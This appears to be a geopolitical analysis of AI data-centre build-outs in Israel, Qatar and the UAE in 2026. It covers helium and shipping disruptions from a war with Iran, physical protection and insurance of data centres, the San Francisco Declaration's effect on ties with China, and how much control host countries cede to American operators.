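The lost trains mattered to chipmakers because Qatar's gas plants also collect helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. AOG Digital put the lost helium at about 310 million cubic feet a year. A standard shipping container for liquid helium holds roughly a million cubic feet of the gas, so this is about six containers a week. The Express Tribune's *Iran attacks wipe out 17% of Qatar’s LNG capacity* (2026) gives the loss as 14 percent of Qatar's output. Since Qatar made about a third of the world's helium:

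14 percent × one-third ≈ 5 percent of world supply

The general shutdown took much more helium off the market, though for a shorter time. Industrial Info Resources' *QatarEnergy Declares Force Majeure on Long-Term LNG Contracts* (2026) cites an analyst's estimate that the world could lose about 11 percent of its helium supply in 2026. The analyst made that estimate early in the war, before it was clear how long the plants would stay shut, so the real figure may be higher.

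Taiwan's chipmakers were badly exposed. In 2025 they bought nearly 88 percent of their imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korean manufacturers bought 55 percent of their helium from the Gulf. Neither group could rely on stocks for long, because liquid helium evaporates in storage.

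Governments and buyers had to look elsewhere for helium. On 10 July China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its own supply. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, took the ban as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption. Within days, Wang (2026) reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that American suppliers had taken the lead in all three markets. In October the US government classed helium as a critical material because of its role in chipmaking (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

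The helium shortage doesn't seem to have held back AI chips much. Nvidia's data centre sales were still enormous in the three months to late October, which would have been difficult if its suppliers' factories had been idle. Helium is a tiny part of the cost of an AI chip, so chipmakers can usually outbid other buyers. But they have swapped one dominant supplier, Qatar, for another, the United States. Wang (2026) pointed out the risk of this at the end of July, in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. Qatar may also struggle to win all these customers back.

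### Ships and cables

Estimates of traffic through Hormuz differ widely. Schuler (2026), in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*, reported 308 crossings in a week in mid-November, or 44 a day, compared with about 138 a day before the war. In early December, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reported the equivalent of about eight a day. The second count includes only ships that broadcast their position, and many tankers now cross with their transponders off, a practice Tan (2026) described in September in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*.

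This has kept oil moving, and the Gulf's oil exports in October were only 26 percent below their pre-war level. But the crossing is still dangerous, and Schuler reports seven attacks on tankers in one reporting period in November.

AI chips are light and valuable enough to transport by air. Transformers, generators and large cooling units normally come by sea, and ships can reach Qatar's ports only through the Strait of Hormuz. The UAE can unload equipment at Fujairah, on its outer coast, and move it inland by road, while Israel has ports on the Mediterranean. Qatar therefore has the hardest construction job of the three, and its chip allowance ends in 2028. It has also ruled out gas pipelines that bypass the strait, according to TradeArabia's *Qatar sees LNG expansion starting in 2027, rules out pipeline bypass* (2026).

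Undersea cables were a weak point before this war. In 2024 the cargo ship Rubymar, whose crew had abandoned it after a Houthi missile strike, apparently dragged its anchor across three cables in the Red Sea. Repairs took months. More cables failed near Jeddah in September 2025, slowing some of Microsoft's cloud traffic. A repair ship has to stay in roughly one place for days, which is dangerous in waters where tankers come under fire.

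Cables are particularly important to the UAE because it wants to export AI services. Serving customers abroad requires a reliably fast connection, whereas a company training a model can tolerate a slow one for a while.

### Burying, spreading and shooting down

Israel has more experience protecting buildings from missiles, though it can't protect all of them. In the June 2025 war, Iran hit laboratories at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot and forced the Bazan oil refinery in Haifa to shut. Some of the country's computers are underground. Oracle opened a data centre in Jerusalem in 2021 that goes nine floors down.

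The UAE is also considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Burial protects the chips and data, but the cooling equipment stays at the surface, and the grid connection usually does too. The cooling equipment is large because practically all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so a 200-megawatt site must get rid of about 200 megawatts of heat. An attacker could still stop the computers by hitting the cooling equipment or the grid connection. The owner would then have to replace pumps or transformers, which is slow but much cheaper than replacing tens of thousands of GPUs.

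Air defences have trouble with numbers. Suppose that they stop 95 percent of drones, each independently of the others, and that Iran sends 20 at one site:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent chance that at least one gets through

An Iranian attack drone costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000, while one rack of Blackwell GPUs costs millions of dollars. A single drone can cut the power to a large campus or start a fire there, though it won't destroy the whole site.

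Developers can also spread their computers over several sites, as the UAE reportedly plans to do with later phases of its Abu Dhabi campus. One strike then does less damage, but the air force has more places to defend, and each site needs its own power connection. Splitting a large training job between distant sites slows it down. Spreading out is easier for companies that mainly use their computers to answer users' questions, since each site can work largely on its own.

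### Insurance

Ordinary commercial property policies usually exclude war damage, so a data centre in the Gulf needs separate cover for it. The price of war cover can rise quickly, as it did for shipping. Before the war, insuring a ship for one trip through Hormuz cost about 0.125 percent of its value. The rate rose to between 0.2 and 0.4 percent in the days before the first strikes, and then another four- to sixfold in early March.

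A data centre needs cover all year. At an assumed premium of 1 percent, the $30 billion Stargate UAE cluster would pay:

$30 billion × 0.01 = $300 million a year

If the cluster held 430,000 GPUs and rented out 70 percent of their time at $3 an hour, it would earn almost $8 billion a year, so it could afford the premium. It would be harder to find insurers willing to risk anything like $30 billion on one site. The government might have to take on much of the risk. Israel already does this to some extent, through a state fund that compensates owners for direct war damage to property.

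### Is the Gulf too exposed?

The evidence against putting important compute in the Gulf is substantial. AWS still had no repair date after six months. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus by September, although it was expected to take a fifth of the capacity. The war is an obvious reason to hesitate, but price or contract terms could also explain the delay.

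Yet investment has continued. The Saudi company Humain's October plan with Nvidia, which Hancock describes as part of a deepening relationship, and the November announcements for Qatar and Israel all came months after the attacks. The companies and governments involved had seen what happened to AWS. Announcements and approvals require little commitment, so Nebius's decision in November to lease more space in Israel is better evidence of confidence. There is less such evidence from the Gulf.

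The Gulf is a reasonable place for compute that its owner can do without for several months. An American cloud company with data centres on several continents can absorb a strike on its Abu Dhabi site as a financial loss. Local governments are in a worse position because they want to run services such as hospitals and public administration on computers at home. Those services need a tested backup abroad, even if that means giving up some of the legal control that made local computers attractive.

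### What the declaration adds

The declaration adds almost nothing to physical protection. Its definition of critical infrastructure clearly covers data centres and ports, but the signatories promised to strengthen their own policies against "undue access, influence or control", which describes hostile investment and spying better than missile attacks. They did not promise to share air defences, pay for repairs or come to each other's aid.

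Qatar already had a stronger promise from Washington in Trump's 2025 executive order, which specifically covered the country's critical infrastructure. Iran struck Ras Laffan less than six months later. The United States was already at war with Iran by then, so the order could add little deterrence.

Three weeks after Qatar signed the declaration, Al-Kaabi called for "a complete ban on militarily targeting energy infrastructure" that every country would accept. Such a ban would need Iran's agreement, and probably a change of attitude in Washington, since Trump repeatedly threatened to destroy Iranian infrastructure during the war. The laws of war already protect civilian buildings, but a data centre can lose that protection if it makes an effective contribution to military action. This is harder to judge when a company serves both banks and armed forces from the same building.

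The proposed working groups could help limit the damage from an attack. Members could keep a shared stock of large power transformers, which can take years to obtain. They could also agree on legal terms for holding one another's backups, or help chipmakers line up a second source of helium before the next shortage. Qatar and the UAE would still need air defences to stop an attack.

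## What could siding with Washington cost the three?

By early December 2026, signing the San Francisco Declaration had not visibly damaged Israel's, Qatar's or the UAE's relations with China. Beijing criticised the pact but announced no measures against the three countries, and most of their trade with China has little to do with AI. Dependence on the United States is probably the bigger long-term drawback, though much of that dependence comes from buying American chips and would exist without the declaration.

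### Trade with China

China is the largest trading partner of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the six-country bloc that includes Qatar and the UAE, according to Meiton and Jerdén's *China and the Gulf states beyond the Iran war* (2026). They add that the relationship is more lopsided than its size suggests, because Chinese imports increasingly compete with the industries the Gulf states want to build.

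The three countries' ties with China differ a lot. The trade and energy figures below are approximate and for 2024, before the war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz:

| | Israel | Qatar | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods trade with China | Over $20 billion | $24 billion | $100 billion |
| Energy sales to China | Negligible | 18 million tonnes of LNG | 700,000 barrels of oil a day |
| Chinese telecoms and cloud | Little in the mobile networks | Huawei equipment in mobile networks | Huawei equipment in mobile networks; Alibaba data centres in Dubai |
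| Chinese role in ports | Runs a terminal in Haifa | Helped build Hamad Port but does not run it | Runs a terminal at Khalifa Port |

Qatar sold almost a quarter of its LNG to China and supplied almost a quarter of China's LNG imports. At a typical price of about $520 a tonne, those sales were worth over $9 billion a year. The Chinese state companies Sinopec and CNPC have agreed to buy 11 million tonnes a year from Qatar's LNG expansion for 27 years, and they own small stakes in it.

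At $70 a barrel, the UAE sells China about $18 billion of oil a year, and CNPC owns 8 percent of Abu Dhabi's main onshore oil concession. Dubai also imports Chinese goods and re-exports a large share of them to the rest of the Middle East and Africa. Israel's trade with China is mostly imports, so it has less export income to lose, but it relies on Chinese cars, electronics and components.

### Which ties the declaration could reach

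No clause in the reported text obviously covers oil and gas sales. The passage on excessive dependence concerns suppliers, and China is the customer for oil and gas. Trade in ordinary consumer goods should be unaffected too.

Ports are the clearest target. The state-controlled Shanghai International Port Group has run the Bayport terminal in Haifa since 2021, under a 25-year concession. American officials objected to the deal because the terminal is near an Israeli naval base and US warships visit Haifa. They worried that the operator could watch ships or collect data.

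Bayport fits the declaration's definition of critical infrastructure, which names terminals and covers the unauthorised exposure of data, according to Times of Oman. But the declaration calls only for stronger enforcement of Israel's own policies, and the committee Israel set up in 2019 to screen foreign investments is advisory and was designed for new deals. Israel could therefore comply by tightening security at Bayport while leaving the concession in place until 2046. Australia, another signatory, has a similar problem in Darwin, where a Chinese company holds a 99-year lease on the port. The Australian government promised in 2025 to return the port to Australian hands.

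The Chinese shipping company COSCO has a 35-year concession at Khalifa Port in Abu Dhabi. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the UAE had stopped construction at the port after American officials warned that China was secretly building a military facility there. The commercial terminal stayed open. This suggests that Washington can get a Gulf state to remove a specific risk without making it end the whole business relationship.

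Telecoms would be harder, because the declaration's second class of assets includes communications systems and Huawei has supplied equipment to mobile operators in both Gulf countries. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building data centres and telecom networks in the region. Much of this infrastructure still operates, although G42 has given up its Chinese suppliers.

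The UAE has resisted American pressure over Huawei before. In 2021 it suspended talks on buying F-35 fighter jets, partly because Washington wanted limits on its use of Chinese technology. Replacing the equipment would be affordable, though. When the United Kingdom ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, it estimated the cost at up to £2 billion, or roughly $40 per person:

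UAE: 11 million people × $40 ≈ $440 million

Qatar: 3 million people × $40 ≈ $120 million

The real cost could be several times higher because Gulf networks may use more Huawei equipment, but it would still be small compared with the $30 billion Stargate UAE cluster.

The power supply for AI is a less obvious problem. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, is building a solar and battery project meant to deliver 1 gigawatt around the clock, as much as Stargate UAE needs. It chose Chinese suppliers for the panels and batteries. A strict reading of the clause on excessive dependence would cover these purchases, but few suppliers elsewhere could match the price and volume.

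Software is harder still to police. Chinese companies publish many of their AI models openly, so anyone can download one and run it on Nvidia chips without sending data to China. In 2025, G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university released K2 Think, a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Week argues that the United States may struggle to counter such models because its policy focuses on chips. The declaration's reported text does not clearly forbid them.

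Washington may ask for more than the declaration does. The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America’s Next AI Security Test* (2026) argues that significant loopholes for Chinese technology risks remain in the Gulf, even after the new American rules that followed the Nvidia scandal. If American officials agree, they could make later chip licences conditional on removing Chinese equipment, which would be much harder to refuse than a request from a working group.

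### How Beijing responded

China's first official response was mild. At a press conference the day after the signing, a Bloomberg reporter asked about the agreement. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI belonged to everyone and that countries should not divide over it by ideology or form "exclusive groupings" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*). She did not criticise any of the nine partners by name or threaten a response. At the same event, she praised Chinese envoys' work in the Middle East and promised continued help with peace in the Gulf.

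Beijing was sharper about the American rule on remote access to chips than about the declaration. On 17 November another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said China would do what was necessary to protect its interests (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*). The declaration's signatories also say they want to resist economic coercion. The difference in tone makes sense, since the rule, unlike the declaration, directly restricts Chinese companies.

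Science and Technology Daily, the official newspaper of China's science ministry, published two commentaries. The longer one, *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, appeared on 24 November and accuses Washington of politicising supply chains and attaching political conditions to cooperation. It argues that AI is inherently international, combining American software frameworks, East Asian manufacturing, European governance experience and emerging-market uses. Excluding China, it says, would therefore raise costs, slow development and deprive other countries' companies of a large market. The Chinese version, Zhang Mengran's *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (2026), uses "de-Sinicization" where the English version has "decoupling".

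Science and Technology Daily published the second commentary, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, a day later. It is mostly a shorter version of the first. It says the signatories are "building an exclusive small circle" in the name of security, and that a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone. Neither commentary mentions Israel, Qatar or the UAE.

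The newspaper has a point about cost. Chinese equipment is often the cheapest, so a buyer that rules it out will usually pay more. The longer commentary also cites an Associated Press report from June that American export controls had helped Chinese chipmakers grow and weakened Nvidia's position in China. But China also uses supply chains politically. It has restricted rare-earth exports and gives its own companies plenty of help against foreign competitors.

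No reports of Chinese retaliation against the three had appeared by early December. China has punished American allies before, including two that signed the declaration. In 2017 it restricted tourism and some business with South Korea over an American missile-defence system. In 2020 it blocked Australian goods such as wine and barley after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. China spared iron ore, which its steel mills needed. Qatari gas is similarly hard to replace, especially while the war limits supply.

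Israel is easier for China to punish quietly. In late 2023, Israeli companies complained that Chinese suppliers were delaying electronic components by demanding extra paperwork. Beijing never announced a restriction, so it had none to defend or withdraw. If China is retaliating in the same way over the declaration, outsiders might not be able to see it yet.

Israel's history also suggests that China can tolerate a lot of cooperation with Washington. Under American pressure, Israel cancelled the sale of an airborne radar system to China in 2000 and later ended all arms sales there. Trade between the two countries was only about $1 billion then and has since grown more than twentyfold.

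### Pressure to choose

China also offers benefits to countries that stay on good terms with it. In July it announced the creation of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* lists other promises, including 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and AI centres with the Arab League and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Qatar and the UAE belong to the Arab League, and the UAE is also in BRICS. The offer does not include advanced chips, which the two countries need most.

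Washington responded by drafting a letter to the 35 governments that had signed its June statement on AI. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and warned that countries joining China's framework would probably be excluded from the American coalition, according to *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), citing Reuters. China's foreign ministry replied that each country had the right to choose its partners.

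Many of these countries have been joining more or less everything. Hamzawy and Selfe (*In the Middle East and North Africa, America and China Converge*, 2026) expect the region's middle powers to keep hedging between Washington and Beijing, and think both great powers would benefit from accepting this. Meiton and Jerdén also expect the Gulf states to hedge. They find that the war has eroded trust in the United States but that Gulf governments don't see China, which has stayed passive, as an alternative protector.

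The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May that his country was not hedging on technology. That can be true of AI chips while the UAE keeps selling oil to China and letting COSCO run a terminal. Siding with Washington would hurt the UAE most if Washington decided that a country couldn't separate technology from its other business with China.

### What the Shenzhen talks could mean

Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, four days after the signing. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they greeted each other warmly and that Trump told Xi "we are never going to have a problem" while both were in charge. It was their third meeting of the year, and they expected to meet again in Miami in December.

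China and the United States agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. Xi also called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an official Chinese account that does not mention the declaration. Trump was less keen than Xi on international rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

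They left the main disputes over technology open. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported that a separate meeting that day between Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also brought no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. The US-China trade truce and China's suspension of some of its rare-earth controls both run only until 10 January 2027.

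Continued friendliness between Washington and Beijing would make signing less risky for Qatar and the UAE. Beijing could hardly punish them for cooperating with Washington while Xi was doing the same. But they might have made sacrifices that Washington was no longer making itself. By May, it had already approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China. If Trump allowed more as part of a trade deal, Chinese buyers could compete with Gulf buyers for Nvidia's supply, and a Gulf company that had given up Chinese suppliers would get less in return.

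If the truce collapsed, Washington would probably press its partners to cut more Chinese ties, and Beijing would have less reason to show restraint. The three would have no part in the talks that decided whether the truce held. Al-Monitor's *Gulf tech ambitions face Trump-Xi test* (2026) said before the leaders' September meeting that Gulf technology powers had plenty at stake.

### How much control the host gives up

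Qatar and the UAE could become dependent on the American companies that run their chips. American companies are to operate two-thirds of the chips approved for Qatar, and the draft agreement with the UAE gave them four-fifths. They decide which customers to serve, within the limits of American law. The host government can tax the data center and cut off its electricity, but it can't easily make the operator run a particular program for one of its ministries.

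American law applies to American companies even when they operate abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can demand data from an American company even if the data is stored in another country. Washington could also use sanctions to stop an operator from serving a customer in Doha or Abu Dhabi.

Operators can cut off customers without an order from Washington. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the Israeli military was using the company's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Many people welcomed the decision, but it also showed governments worried about sovereignty that a foreign company could withdraw some of the services a military uses, even in one of America's closest partners.

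Licences give Washington slower but broader power. GPUs already in a data centre would keep working if it stopped approving exports, but the owner couldn't replace them. If they last five years and the owner normally replaces a fifth each year, two years without deliveries would leave:

100 percent − (2 × 20 percent) = 60 percent of the original capacity

The remaining chips would also be older than competitors' chips. If a country had moved its hospitals and ministries onto AI, they would be affected well before the last chip failed.

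The usual reply is that no country as small as these three can build the whole supply chain. A factory for advanced chips costs more than $20 billion and needs Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and thousands of experienced engineers. Even the European Union, with 450 million people, is likely to miss its target of making a fifth of the world's chips by 2030, and the United States depends on Taiwan for chips. Israel's phrase "Collaborative Sovereignty" rests on the same reasoning.

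The reply is right about factories, but it doesn't justify every contract. In a US-led supply chain, a host country can still insist on owning some of the chips, holding the encryption keys to its own data, or reserving capacity for local users. It can also keep essential services on computers run by a local company. Qatar's state AI company will be able to do some of this with up to 100,000 chips, but Israel's government has little money to do the same.

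### What the hosts can bargain with

The Gulf states have energy, capital and sites that American companies want. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) argues that Washington now values these states as emerging partners in the physical infrastructure of AI, as well as for their oil, shipping lanes and military bases.

Resistance to data centres in the United States makes those sites more valuable. San Francisco and Oakland both paused new data centres in October 2026, and Oakland later extended its pause through October 2027, Maxwell reports. A study for San Francisco's planning department found that a 50-megawatt data centre could use as much electricity as 25,000 homes. Abu Dhabi is offering a single campus with a capacity of 5 gigawatts, 100 times that of the data centre in the study.

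The economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts to the host country after a foreign company builds something expensive there. Before construction, the company can go elsewhere, so the host offers generous terms. Afterwards, the company can't move its mine or oil well, so the host can demand a larger share. Gulf governments did this in the 1970s, when they took control of their oil industries from Western companies.

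Nationalisation would work less well with AI data centres than with oil fields. An oil field keeps its value after a government takes it over, and the government can hire engineers from many countries to run it. The chips in a seized data centre would lose value every year, and the new owner would need Washington's permission to replace them. The host government therefore has to stay on good terms with Washington to get each new generation of chips. It could still use its control of land and electricity to win better prices or more local capacity when a company wants to expand.

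Qatar and the UAE have the most leverage before they invest their capital, when they can delay an investment in an American company or make it conditional on better access to chips. Once the money is in the United States, Washington could freeze it in a serious dispute, though that would frighten other investors. Israel has no spare energy or comparable investment fund. Its best bargaining asset is its engineers, whom Nvidia would struggle to replace quickly.

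### Protests in the Philippines

People who live near a site may suffer harms that their government doesn't. In the Philippines, another member of Pax Silica, more than 70 organisations have formed a network to oppose the planned industrial hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. Maxwell, drawing on The New York Times, reports that farmers, students and activists fear the hub will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

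Government estimates put the hub's water use at up to 90 million litres a day. At 150 litres per person, that would supply:

90 million ÷ 150 = 600,000 people

Protests on that scale are much less likely in Qatar or the UAE, where the authorities restrict demonstrations and most residents are foreigners who could lose their right to stay. Fewer people also live on the desert sites. But both countries get most of their drinking water from desalination, which uses a lot of energy, so a data centre that cools itself by evaporating water would still increase demand for water and energy.

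Israel is more like the Philippines. It has an active opposition, independent courts and planning procedures that let residents object. Its developers want land and grid connections in the crowded centre, where a large data centre could become a local political issue even among people who support the alliance with Washington.
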